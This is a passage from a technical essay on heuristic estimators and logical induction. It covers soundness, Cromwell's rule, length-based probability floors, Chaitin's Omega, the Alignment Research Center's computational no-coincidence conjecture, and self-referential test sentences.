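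An earlier section derived strong soundness from the convergence of prices, but the trader above gives a more direct proof. The price only has to fall below each threshold once after the trader starts checking for that threshold, so the trader would also exploit a price that repeatedly fell towards 0 and recovered. This shows, without the convergence theorem, that the lower limit of an unrefuted sentence's price must be positive.

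The criterion still allows a price of 0 on a single day, because the trader then gets only finitely many free shares. The same holds for any finite number of bad days, so no finite record of prices can show that a reasoner is a logical inductor.

### Is non-dogmatism a principle of rational belief?

The usual defence of non-dogmatism is Cromwell's rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Under Bayes' theorem, the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence.

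For example, suppose a reasoner treats each instance of a universal sentence as a fair coin flip but reserves one chance in a million for the possibility that all of them hold. After 20 successful checks, the probability of the universal sentence is just over 1/2. After 40, the probability that it is false is less than one in a million. Without the reserve, the probability of the universal sentence would stay at 0 after any number of checks. For this reason, Hutter and colleagues call non-dogmatism crucial for Bayesian inductive reasoning. The example also shows that a non-dogmatic reasoner that updates by Bayes' theorem can learn from confirmed instances, so the two routes to trivial soundness often occur together.

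Philosophers debate a broader principle, usually called regularity, that every possible proposition should have positive probability. One objection concerns a dart that lands at a random point on a line. At most n points can each have probability 1/n or more, so the points with positive probability can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A line has too many points to number, so most of them must have probability 0. This objection doesn't apply to sentences, which can be numbered and given weights such as 2⁻ᵏ.

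Another objection does affect them. Let x be the probability that a fair coin tossed forever always lands heads, and y the probability that every toss after the first lands heads. Both events are an endless run of heads, so it seems that x = y. But the first toss is independent of the others, so x = y/2, and both must be 0. The same reasoning applies to the sentence "f(n) = 1 for every n", where f is a function with outputs 0 and 1 and no apparent structure.

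A defender of regularity can consistently reply that nobody knows the values of f to be independent, but this gives up the presumption of independence. In the example with the reserve, each success makes the others more likely, so the step x = y/2 fails. Under the presumption, the first n values all equal 1 with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the sentence that all values of f equal 1 gets probability 0. An estimator therefore cannot apply the presumption to every value of f and also be non-dogmatic about this sentence.

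Cromwell's rule is also less forceful for heuristic estimators, because they can revise an estimate of 0. For example, the estimate for "only finitely many numbers x have both x and x + 1 prime" starts at 0 and rises to 1 once the estimator takes into account that one of x and x + 1 is even. Garrabrant and colleagues adapt the rule to such reasoners by saying that they should not get stuck at 0 on a sentence without a disproof. Soundness requires only that they not get stuck at 0 on a true sentence. The danger of irrecoverable error is therefore a good argument for soundness, but it gives no reason to keep false sentences above 0 when they have not been disproved. A defender of the rule can answer that nobody knows in advance which of the sentences without a disproof are false, so the safe policy is to protect all of them.

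Christiano and colleagues ask whether any sentence should have some chance of being true "just because". They imagine that above some N, every prime p that anyone checks has p + 2 composite. They agree that one should eventually stop expecting more twin primes, despite the argument from independence, but they ask whether there must be an overlooked argument that would have lowered the estimate. A reasoner that reserves a one-in-a-million chance for a sentence being true "just because" can adapt to the observations equally well whether or not such an argument exists, so this reserve leaves the question open.

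A floor seems sensible for a reasoner that has to make bets, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic reasoning to combine deductive estimates with updating on observations. But it is misleading to cite the resulting soundness as evidence that the reasoner can find explanations. A designer who wants both a floor and a meaningful soundness claim should build the floor as a separate component and make the claim only about the deductive estimator.

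### What soundness demands of a deductive estimator

With these routes closed, soundness becomes a strong claim about universal sentences. Take the sentence "every number k has property ψ", and let qₖ be the estimated chance that ψ fails at k if it holds for all smaller numbers. The probability that ψ never fails is

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

If no qₖ equals 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … is finite. The chance of failure must therefore approach 0 fast enough to keep that sum finite.

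Laplace's rule gives qₖ = 1/(k + 1). The chance of failure approaches 0, but the sum diverges, so the product is 0. After a million successful checks, the product for the remaining instances is still 0. If qₖ is instead 1/(k + 1)², the sum is finite and the product is 1/2. After a million successful checks, the product for the remaining instances is about 0.999999. In this case, checking brings the estimate close to 1 without any generalising from examples, because the remaining chances of failure add up to so little.

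Christiano and colleagues say a sound estimator needs an argument that the instance ψ(n) has probability extremely close to 1 when n is large. This assumes that the instances are independent. If an argument showed that the instances were either all true or all false, each instance could have probability 1/2, and so could the universal sentence. Defining qₖ as the probability that ψ fails at k, given that it holds in all smaller cases, allows for this, since q₁ would be 1/2 and every later qₖ would be 0.

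Goldbach's conjecture is an example of convergence. An even number n is the sum of two numbers in about n/2 ways, and under the presumption of independence each pair consists of two primes with probability about 1/ln² n. For n = 10,000, this gives about 59 expected pairs of primes, and the chance of having none is about e⁻⁵⁹. The chance falls so quickly as n grows that the sum of these chances over all larger even numbers is below 10⁻²³. Once someone has checked the conjecture up to 10,000, this crude argument makes the conjecture almost certain.

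The sentence "for every x above 2, x and x + 1 are not both prime" is true because one of the two numbers is always even. Without that fact, a reasoner would estimate the chance of failure at x as about 1/ln² x. This is larger than 1/x, so the sum of these chances over all x diverges and the sentence gets probability 0. Checking the first million cases barely helps, because the estimated chance of failure at each of the next thousand is still about 1 in 191, and the probability that they all succeed is only about 0.5%. Using the fact about even numbers reduces every chance of failure to 0.

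For a deductive estimator, soundness means that every true universal sentence has an argument that makes the sum of its remaining chances of failure finite, whatever arguments a doubter has already presented. The argument need not be a proof. Christiano and colleagues summarise the idea as "everything happens for a reason". A counterexample would be a structureless function f that happened to output 1 for every number, with no argument that made this likely.

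They doubt that anyone can prove an interesting estimator sound, because the proof would have to rule out coincidences of this kind, and no known technique seems able to do that even for one such sentence. They would find a deductive estimator extremely interesting even if it were only plausibly sound.

### A checklist

Someone assessing a soundness claim can work through these tests:

1. Check that the claim covers sentences about infinitely many numbers. A claim about finite objects alone is trivial, because checking every case is a proof.
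2. Give the estimator the argument from independence for twin primes and ask for the probability of "there are only finitely many". A purely deductive estimator returns 0, and a positive answer suggests a floor or a reserve for undiscovered reasons.
3. Ask the designer to remove any such floor or reserve and argue for soundness again.
4. Pad an argument with filler, and present a long argument with no relevant content. Neither should change the estimate.
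5. Present a thousand confirmed instances of a property and ask about an instance that nobody has examined. If the estimate rises without any argument connecting it to the others, the estimator is generalising from examples.
6. Choose true universal sentences that start at 0, such as the one about x and x + 1, including some that the designer has not seen. For each one, ask for the argument that raises the estimate and check that it makes the chances of failure add up to a finite total.

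## How far above zero a true sentence should stay

A sound estimator can still leave a true sentence at one in a trillion forever, since soundness requires only that the upper limit be above 0. Christiano and colleagues expect more of a good estimator, and propose a minimum that depends on the sentence's length. For some small constant ε, every true sentence φ should satisfy

upper limit of φ > ε × 2^(−|φ|),

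where |φ| is the length of φ in bits. They call this ε-soundness.

If ε = 1/100, a true 20-bit sentence must have an upper limit above about 1 in 100 million. A true sentence of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text, needs an upper limit above about 10⁻³⁰³. These minimums are tiny because there are so many sentences, and a reasoner that has almost ruled out an enormous number of them should expect to be wrong about a few.

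### The counting argument

The argument for this formula assumes a prefix-free code, in which no sentence's code is the beginning of another's. Any code can be made prefix-free by putting the length of each sentence's code first. For a 1,000-bit sentence, the length takes 10 binary digits. Repeating each digit and adding 01 at the end makes a 22-bit prefix. A reader scans the prefix in pairs until the first pair of unequal digits, which marks the end of the length, and then uses the length to find the end of the sentence.

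An endless sequence of fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, begins with the code of φ with probability 2^(−|φ|). Under a prefix-free code, the sequence can begin with the code of at most one sentence, so these probabilities sum to at most 1 over all sentences. Without a prefix-free code, the sum could be infinite. For example, if every string of bits were the code of a sentence, the strings of each length would add 1 to the sum.

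Suppose the estimates are calibrated, so that among sentences with an upper limit of p, a fraction p are true. Each sentence at or below its minimum then has a chance of at most ε × 2^(−|φ|) of being true. Adding these chances over sentences of every length gives the expected number of violations, meaning true sentences at or below their minimum, which is at most ε. With ε = 1/100, the chance of even one violation is therefore at most 1%. Christiano and colleagues think the requirement is fairly likely to hold even with ε = 1, and almost certain to as ε shrinks towards 0.

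If a sound estimator has only finitely many violations at ε = 1, a smaller ε removes them all, because soundness gives each of the true sentences involved a positive upper limit, and some ε puts every minimum below the corresponding limit. Beyond soundness, ε-soundness rules out only infinite sequences of truths whose upper limits fall further and further below 2^(−|φ|).

Combined with the rule for negation, the requirement gives a test of truth. If arguments can keep the estimate for φ permanently above 1 − ε × 2^(−|not φ|), the upper limit of "not φ" is too low for "not φ" to be true, so φ is true. Under plain soundness, this conclusion follows only when the lower limit of φ is exactly 1.

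### What the assumption of calibration carries

This argument depends mainly on calibration. Any particular sentence is either true or false, so "the expected number of violations" makes sense only if the estimates match the frequency of truths across many sentences. Christiano and colleagues say earlier in the same paper that a heuristic estimator's outputs need not be calibrated, so the counting argument relies on a property that their definition doesn't guarantee.

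Nobody could check calibration at the tiny probabilities that matter here. If a billion sentences had estimates near 10⁻³⁰³ and none turned out to be true, the real frequency of truths could still be one in ten billion, about 10²⁹³ times the estimates. Any confidence in such estimates has to come from good calibration on moderate ones.

The assumption also concerns upper limits, which no program can compute in general, rather than the estimates a reader sees on a given occasion. Those estimates can be badly calibrated when someone selects the arguments, as in the series example. The upper limit is a better candidate for calibration because the defender can reply.

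The argument assumes only half of calibration, that truths are no more common among nearly excluded sentences than the estimates suggest. The sentences needn't be independent, because expected numbers add up even for related events. But an estimator with systematic errors could give far too little probability to an infinite family of related truths, and the argument assumes this doesn't happen. A designer can therefore use the counting argument to decide how large the minimum should be for an estimator that is broadly right, but it is weak evidence that any particular estimator meets that condition.

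The minimum also doesn't rule out trivial soundness. A non-dogmatic reasoner with true axioms that gives every undisproved sentence φ a probability of at least 2^(−|φ|) satisfies ε-soundness for every ε below 1, so the checks from the previous section are still necessary.

### Why the minimum cannot be much higher

Let X be a number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are random. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ sentences of the form "the first 800 digits of X are s", one for each string s, and exactly one of them is true. An estimator with no information about the digits can only give each sentence probability 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴¹.

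Suppose the definition of X and the rest of the wording take 200 bits, so that each sentence has 1,000 bits. The estimate for the true sentence then exceeds 2^(−|φ|) by a factor of 2²⁰⁰. That factor stays roughly the same however many digits the sentences specify, because each extra digit halves the estimate and, by adding one bit to the length, also halves 2^(−|φ|).

A stricter requirement, such as an upper limit above 2^(−|φ|/2), would fail. At 1,000 bits, it would require a probability above 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, but the estimator can assign only 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. Beyond a few hundred digits, every true sentence of this kind would violate the requirement even though the estimator had made no error.

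This reasoning works only for a number whose digits the estimator cannot determine, whatever arguments it receives. π does not qualify because its digits, though they look random, can be calculated.

### Chaitin's Omega

Christiano and colleagues give the example of Chaitin's Omega (Ω), the probability that a program chosen by tossing coins eventually halts. If programs are written in a prefix-free code, each halting program p contributes 2^(−|p|) to Ω. For any computable method of guessing, the chance of getting the first k digits of Ω right is at most c × 2⁻ᵏ, for some constant c.

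However, a limit over arguments can do better than a computable guess, because running programs gives lower bounds that rise towards Ω. Suppose that programs of 2, 4 and 5 bits have halted so far. They contribute 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 11/32, which is 0.01011 in binary. Ω is at least this large, so every claim that it begins 0.00 is false. The claim that it begins 0.01 can now fail only if more programs halt and contribute at least another 5/32.

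A reasoner that updates its probabilities each day can find the first k digits of Ω by trial and error. On day t it runs the first t programs for t steps each, adds up the contributions of those that halt, and gives probability 1 to the claim that Ω begins with the first k digits of this total. The total never falls, so the guess changes at most 2ᵏ − 1 times, and the final guess is correct. The probability of the true sentence about the first k digits therefore converges to 1, far above 2⁻ᵏ. This is consistent with the bound on computable guessing because no program can compute which guess is final.

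Someone could also give a heuristic estimator records of halting programs as arguments. It is unclear whether a good deductive estimator would ever become confident that no further programs will halt, but the randomness of Ω doesn't rule this out. Christiano and colleagues' example therefore doesn't establish that every estimator must stay near 2⁻ᵏ.

The example also works for estimates that settle if it uses a number that is random in a stronger sense. Let Ω′ be the probability that a program halts when it can consult the device from earlier sections, which reveals which ordinary programs halt. Claims about the digits of Ω′ are still sentences of arithmetic. As before, the estimator receives all possible arguments one at a time in a fixed order. If the estimates settle, a program with the device can find the settled values to any accuracy by checking whether an estimate will ever again move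 by more than a given amount. But no program with the device can guess the first k digits of Ω′ with probability above c × 2⁻ᵏ, for some constant c. If the estimator is linear and respects proofs, its settled estimates are such a guess, so they obey the same bound.

If estimates can swing forever, no choice of number gives a bound. The worthless but weakly complete estimator from an earlier section gives every truth an upper limit of 1, including truths about the digits of Ω′. So the claim that we can't require much more than 2^(−|φ|) applies only to estimators whose estimates settle.

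### A similar bound for logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a minimum of this kind for logical induction. For each logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that every sentence φ that the axioms don't refute has a limiting price of at least C × 2^(−κ(φ)), where κ(φ) is the length of the shortest program that prints φ, again in a prefix-free code. The idea is that a trader can divide its budget among all sentences, giving larger shares to those with shorter programs, and profit if any price falls too far below the corresponding share.

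A program can always contain φ and print it, so κ(φ) exceeds |φ| by at most a constant. For repetitive sentences, κ(φ) is far smaller than |φ|. A sentence with a million zeros in a row has more than a million bits, so the minimum based on length is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If a 300-bit program prints the sentence, the minimum based on complexity is about C × 10⁻⁹⁰.

The counting argument also works with κ(φ) in place of |φ|, because the shortest programs also form a prefix-free code. No program can compute κ(φ), but the length of any program that prints φ is an upper bound on it, which gives a minimum that the estimator's probability for φ must exceed.

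The bound for logical induction is a theorem that doesn't assume calibration. But it applies to every unrefuted sentence, true or false, so it is another built-in floor.

### Finite claims and the length of arguments

Soundness needs a different kind of number for claims about finite objects. For example, if a circuit with n input bits outputs 1 on every input, someone can prove this by checking all 2ⁿ inputs, so any estimator that accepts such proofs is sound for claims of this kind.

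Christiano and colleagues accept the exhaustive check as an explanation but consider it a bad one. It replaces one mystery with another, since nobody knows why every one of the 2ⁿ checks came out right. They suggest measuring the quality of an argument π for φ by a score:

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|,

where |π| is the length of π and logarithms are in base 2. An argument loses points for the surprise that remains after someone has heard it, and for its own length. They regard length as a crude stand-in for how surprising the argument itself is, and don't think this exact formula is right.

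Suppose n = 20, so the circuit has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and suppose the estimator treats each output as a fair coin flip until it receives an argument. The table compares four cases. The last two rows describe circuits with different designs, and their argument lengths are only illustrative.

| Argument | Length in bits | Estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2^(−1,048,576) | −1,048,576 |
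| A check of every input, at one bit each | 1,048,576 | 1 | −1,048,576 |
| "The output is the OR of 20 unrelated bits" | 300 | 0.37 | About −301 |
| "The last gate takes the OR of a bit and its negation" | 100 | 1 | −100 |

The exhaustive check scores no better than giving no argument. The argument about 20 unrelated bits implies that the circuit outputs 0 on each input with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the expected number of zeros is one and the chance of none is about 0.37. This isn't a proof, but it removes almost all of the original surprise and uses 300 bits.

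Christiano and colleagues give 2⁻ⁿ as the initial probability that such a circuit always outputs 1. This looks like a slip, since 2ⁿ independent fair coins all land heads with probability 2^(−2ⁿ). The smaller figure also makes the exhaustive proof as surprising as the claim.

### A condition that counts length

The score leads to a further condition. For some constant δ, every true φ and every set of arguments π⁻ from the doubter, the defender should have a reply π⁺ with

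|π⁺| − log Ẽ(φ, π⁻, π⁺) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ.

The left side is the length of the reply plus the remaining surprise. The right side is an allowance that grows with the lengths of the claim and the doubter's case.

Suppose the claim about the 20-input circuit is 5,000 bits long, δ is 100, and the doubter presents nothing. The allowance is then 5,100 bits. The exhaustive check needs more than a million bits, so it exceeds the allowance, while both structural arguments fit well within it. If the circuit had no structure that someone could describe within the allowance, the estimator would violate the condition.

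A circuit of the same length with only 10 inputs needs no structure, because checking all 1,024 inputs fits within the allowance. This is reasonable because many such circuits could output all 1s by chance. There are up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ claims of that length, and a circuit whose 1,024 outputs were fair coin flips would give all 1s with probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. With 20 inputs the probability is 2^(−1,048,576), far too small for us to expect even one such circuit. The condition therefore requires structure only when chance is not a good enough explanation for the all-1s output.

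The allowance includes |π⁻| because a doubter can present a long list of selected facts, as in the series example, and the defender may need a long list to counter it. Christiano and colleagues don't think this term fully solves the problem, and it creates another that they don't mention. The condition doesn't imply soundness for sentences about infinitely many numbers, although they call it a stronger form of soundness. Suppose the estimate for a true sentence is always 2 to the power of minus the total length of the arguments presented. The defender can satisfy the condition by presenting no arguments, since the remaining surprise is |π⁻| and the allowance is larger. But the doubter can push the estimate as close to 0 as they like, and no reply raises it, so the upper limit is 0. A specification that uses this condition should require soundness separately.

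### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The score and the condition both depend on an estimator that nobody has built. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman proposed a precise conjecture that needs no estimator. The conjecture formalizes, for one kind of circuit, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

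The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so that someone could run the circuit backwards. The circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture says that there is a checker V, a program that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and runs in polynomial time, such that:

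- Acceptance: for every circuit C with property P, some advice π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- Rejection: for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

"Polynomial" means that the running time and the advice's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The Alignment Research Center suspects that advice only slightly longer than the circuit would be enough. It suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three wires, which are randomly assigned in every layer, and computes a function chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

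For n = 20, there are 2⁴⁰ inputs that end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all 60-bit strings, each of these inputs has a chance of about 2⁻²⁰ of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We would expect about a million such cases, and the chance that there are none is about e^(−1,048,576), or 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. For general n, the chance that there are none is about e^(−2ⁿ).

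Some circuits have property P anyway. A circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones, so it is easy to see why it has the property. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has some structure that can be pointed out in a short piece of advice.

Chance alone shouldn't produce examples when n is large. A circuit of the suggested kind with n = 20 takes at most about 231,000 bits to describe, so there are at most about 2^231,000 of them. A random rearrangement has property P with probability about 2^(−1,513,000), so we would not expect even one circuit to have it without a reason. For n = 10, the description takes up to about 26,000 bits and the probability is about 2^(−1,477), so coincidences could be common. The conjecture allows for this because a polynomial bound places no real constraint on small circuits.

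### Why reversible circuits

ARC's researchers first considered circuits with n input bits and one output bit, with "always outputs 1" as the surprising property. This version failed because, under some of the most natural ways of choosing a random circuit, most circuits compute a constant function, so always outputting 1 is no coincidence. It also failed because a checker could, without any advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, which is another form of the inductive route to trivial soundness.

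The Alignment Research Center's next version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because even a typical circuit outputs all zeros on only about one input in 2ⁿ. But most random circuits still don't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits solve this problem, as far as the center knows.

The choice of gates still matters. A Toffoli gate flips one bit only when two others are both 1, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates turns all zeros into all zeros and never has property P. A checker that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture for such circuits. Allowing all 40,320 gates avoids this.

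### How the conjecture recasts the two requirements

The acceptance clause corresponds to soundness for estimators, since it requires every true claim to have an argument that makes it plausible. Like the condition with δ, it also limits the length of that argument. The rejection clause excludes trivial solutions, such as a checker that accepts everything. Such a checker meets the acceptance clause without any insight, as does an estimator that puts a floor under every sentence's probability.

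In work on interactive proofs, the acceptance clause is called a completeness condition and the rejection clause is called a soundness condition. The Alignment Research Center uses the terms this way when it calls its soundness condition weaker than the one for proofs.

The conjecture has no counterpart to completeness for estimators, because acceptance doesn't guarantee that a circuit has property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any apparent pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits matter, each with a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of breaking the property, so the property holds with probability about 1/e. V must accept every such circuit that has the property. If nothing else distinguishes these circuits from the 63% that lack it, the only available advice is that the first n bits are unchanged, and this makes V accept both kinds. The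 rejection clause permits this because very few random circuits have such a structure.

The conjecture also omits the doubter. V receives only one piece of advice, so a proof of the conjecture would leave open how an estimator should combine conflicting arguments.

### Between proof and plausibility

The 99% in the rejection clause matters because if V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which a "no" answer has one. The question of whether a circuit has P is in coNP because an input that violates P certifies that the circuit lacks it.

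The equivalence holds because property P can encode any question of this type. Given a circuit C with n inputs and one output, let C′ take three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and leave x and y alone. If C(x) = 1 it also leaves z alone, and if C(x) = 0 it flips every bit of z. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when C(x) = 1. C′ therefore has property P exactly when C never outputs 1. (The Alignment Research Center's note on this construction says that C′ has the property when C *can* output 1, which is evidently a slip.)

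Allowing V to make mistakes on 1% of random circuits makes its task much easier. It can accept any circuit that looks unusual, such as one with odd proportions of gates, without deciding whether the circuit has the property.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) considers only circuits without property P and shows that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies a version with 99% replaced by any percentage below 100. The proof replaces V with a new checker that accepts a circuit C only if V accepts both C and a second circuit, f(C). A program can construct f(C) so that it lacks property P exactly when C lacks P and V accepts C, because whether C meets those two conditions is an NP question.

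If C has property P, the answer is no, so f(C) has the property too and V accepts both. If V accepted C by mistake, f(C) also lacks the property, and V may still reject it. The additional assumption is that V does so at least some fixed fraction of the time. If that fraction is one half, 14 rounds reduce the mistakes from 1% to less than one in a million. The time needed may grow rapidly with each round, but it remains polynomial for any fixed percentage of mistakes.

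The assumption is the weak point, because the translation might map circuits on which V errs to circuits on which V also errs. An ARC researcher replied that he didn't see why the assumption should be true. Another noted that a stronger form of it, together with optimistic assumptions about running time, would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, and doubted that this equivalence would be so easy to show.

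### Objections and attempts to settle it

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson is sceptical. In *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), he suggests that a circuit with such an unlikely property might by default have it for an inscrutable, obfuscated reason. Obfuscation alone doesn't refute the conjecture, because if someone scrambles a simple circuit beyond recognition, the advice can consist of the original circuit and the scrambling steps, which V can repeat. A counterexample would need circuits that have the property but no short record of this kind showing how they were made.

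Another common objection is that many mathematical facts are true for no reason. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, replies with a version of the counting argument. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. The principle doesn't claim those ten have explanations. It applies when coincidences are much more common than such a count predicts. This answers the objection for ordinary coincidences, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the count is unreliable for circuits.

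There is little direct evidence. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with property P had obvious structure. Small circuits are a poor guide, however, because there may be too few of them for one without structure to have the property by chance.

Proving or refuting the conjecture looks very difficult. The Alignment Research Center thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, since a proof would have to rule out any circuit having property P purely by chance. Researchers might still find a specific checker that very plausibly works. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that a refutation would be a major result, because it would prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ. This follows because the required checker exists if NP = coNP. The paper's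 author is nevertheless inclined to think the conjecture false.

A natural way to attempt a refutation is to construct an infinite family of circuits with property P and no short advice. One commenter argued that this must fail, because a proof that every circuit in the family has P could serve as the advice. Neyman replied that the argument rules out only constructive refutations. Someone might still show that every checker misses some circuit without identifying a particular family.

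The undated notes *refuting NCP*, by awestover, describe several unsuccessful attempts to find a counterexample among logical formulas, graphs and circuits. One difficulty was finding a suitable coincidence. Random formulas with many clauses are usually unsatisfiable and usually need exponentially long refutations in standard proof systems, but they may have other kinds of short certificate. Their unsatisfiability is also unsurprising, so the principle doesn't require an explanation for it.

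The circuit conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already seen this happen with random graphs, where the surprising property was having far too many triangles. The analogous principle was true, but they concluded that the setting was too simple for them to learn much about explanation from it. ARC considers an unsatisfying proof of the circuit conjecture more likely than an unsatisfying refutation, and would revise the conjecture if a clever form of sampling made it trivial.

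In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) take a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks, which ARC ultimately wants to explain. In their version, the surprising property is that no input from a given set makes every output negative. For this to be a coincidence, a network with random weights must give nearly independent outputs on different inputs. They find that deep, very wide networks do so exactly when the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages 0 over normally distributed inputs.

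The reason is how correlation passes from one layer to the next. If the activation function's average isn't 0, two inputs that are uncorrelated at one layer become positively correlated at the next. For ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0, a correlation of 0 becomes 1/π, or about 0.32, and further layers bring it towards 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes its average 0, and the correlations then shrink towards 0. The result relies on an approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with the depth. It identifies networks for which the conjecture is worth investigating but doesn't settle the conjecture.

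Dunbar and Aaronson cite a 2025 proof by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of reversible circuits are nearly independent, which implies that property P is rare among these circuits. This supports a premise Hilton considers essential, since he would abandon the conjecture if P were common among random circuits.

No proof or refutation of the conjecture seems to have appeared by October 2026. The Alignment Research Center has moved on to estimators that compete with random sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as more concrete and more directly tied to useful applications, but achieving it would not settle the conjecture.

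## Checking soundness against self-referential sentences and consistency claims

A sentence about its own upper limit makes strong completeness impossible. Christiano and colleagues work through four similar candidates but know of none that makes soundness impossible. They also consider an older kind of unprovable truth, the statement that a list of axioms is consistent.

### Four test sentences

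Each test sentence describes the estimates of its own probability, so we can infer something about the limits of those estimates by assuming that the sentence is true or false. Soundness then rules out an upper limit of 0 for a true sentence and a lower limit of 1 for a false one.

Let L be the sentence "the lower limit of L is 0". If L is true, soundness requires its upper limit to be above 0. If L is false, its lower limit is above 0, and soundness requires that lower limit to be below 1. Both cases are possible, but Christiano and colleagues expect L to be true with an upper limit of 1. If a defender seems to have ensured that the estimate will stay above 0.1, a doubter can point out that this would make L false, and the estimate falls. A low estimate is a reason to think L true, so the estimate rises again, and the cycle repeats forever. L would then violate strong soundness, as the infinite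 series did.

Let K be the sentence "the upper limit of K is 0". If K were true, it would be a true sentence with an upper limit of 0, which soundness forbids. So for every sound estimator, K is false and its upper limit is above 0. Christiano and colleagues expect the estimate for K to oscillate forever, with an upper limit of 1.

K also shows that a sound estimator can't become irrevocably certain of its own soundness, at least if it is linear and respects proofs. Soundness requires that if K is true, its upper limit is above 0. This claim is provably equivalent to "not K". If arguments could permanently keep the estimate for this claim arbitrarily close to 1, the upper limit of K would be 0, so K would be true and the estimator unsound. Christiano and colleagues don't give this argument, but they say that a sound estimator can be unsure of its own soundness.

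G, the sentence used against completeness, states that its own upper limit is below 1. Soundness allows G to be true with an upper limit strictly between 0 and 1, or false with an upper limit of 1 and a lower limit below 1. Christiano and colleagues expect G to be true with an upper limit of 1 − ε. The earlier description of ε as the estimator's probability of its own unsoundness must be restricted to unsoundness for a particular sentence, such as K, or for a limited class, such as the universal sentences. No sentence of arithmetic can state that the estimator is sound for every sentence, because it would have to define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

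Let M be the sentence "the estimate for M always stays below some fixed level less than 1". Christiano and colleagues expect M to be false because, among all possible arguments, some simple one should raise the estimate for M to 1. A record of the estimator running on that argument would then prove M false, and the estimate would fall to 0 and stay there. Christiano and colleagues don't construct the argument, and soundness also allows M to be true with the upper limit of its estimate above 0.

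The table compares these expectations with two programs from earlier sections. One is the proof checker, with true axioms. The other is the weakly complete but worthless program that follows the longest list of claims compatible with the proofs it has received.

| Sentence | Christiano and colleagues expect | Proof checker | Longest-list program |
|---|---|---|---|
| L: lower limit is 0 | True, swings between 0 and 1 | False, stays at 1/2 | True, swings between 0 and 1 |
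| K: upper limit is 0 | False, swings between 0 and 1 | False, stays at 1/2 | False, swings between 0 and 1 |
| G: upper limit is below 1 | True, upper limit 1 − ε | True, stays at 1/2 | False, swings between 0 and 1 |
| M: estimate never gets close to 1 | False, settles at 0 | True, stays at 1/2 | False, settles at 0 |

The truth values differ between columns because each sentence refers to a particular estimator. For the proof checker, for example, M amounts to "M is not provable", which is Gödel's original sentence.

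Both programs are sound, so no self-referential sentence makes soundness impossible on its own. The longest-list program also has five of the six properties that Christiano and colleagues want, at least for simple quantities, so soundness is compatible with those five.

Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to be sound and to have other properties, including deductive reasoning and indifference to irrelevant arguments. Whether soundness is compatible with all of these remains open, and nobody can yet prove that it is, because those two properties have no formal definitions. The four sentences show only that the obvious paradoxes have consistent solutions for such an estimator. Another sentence might still lead to a contradiction, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't clear that an estimator should behave as they describe.

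### Why consistency looks improbable

ZFC, the standard list of axioms for set theory, is infinite. Its consistency, like that of arithmetic, is a universal sentence. Christiano and colleagues use set theory instead of arithmetic because they think people believe axioms are consistent when some structure satisfies them, and describing such structures requires sets.

The sentence "ZFC is consistent" looks false by default, because there are infinitely many proofs, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost surely will. A non-dogmatic reasoner would still keep the probability of consistency above 0, but to do the same, a deductive estimator needs an argument that makes the chances of a contradiction add up to a finite total.

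The default probability of consistency depends on how quickly the chance of reaching a contradiction falls as proofs get longer. Suppose there are 2ⁿ proofs of length n. If each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of reaching a contradiction, we expect one contradiction at every length, and the probability of consistency is 0. If the chance is 4⁻ⁿ, we expect one contradiction over all lengths together, and the probability of consistency is about 0.34. Christiano and colleagues concede that the count isn't entirely clear, but they still think a reasonable estimator would treat any list of axioms as almost surely inconsistent until it found structure in them that explained why they might be consistent.

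### Building the universe of sets

One explanation would be that some set V satisfies the axioms, meaning that every axiom is true when "all sets" means "all members of V". Everything the axioms imply is then also true of V, so they can't imply a contradiction.

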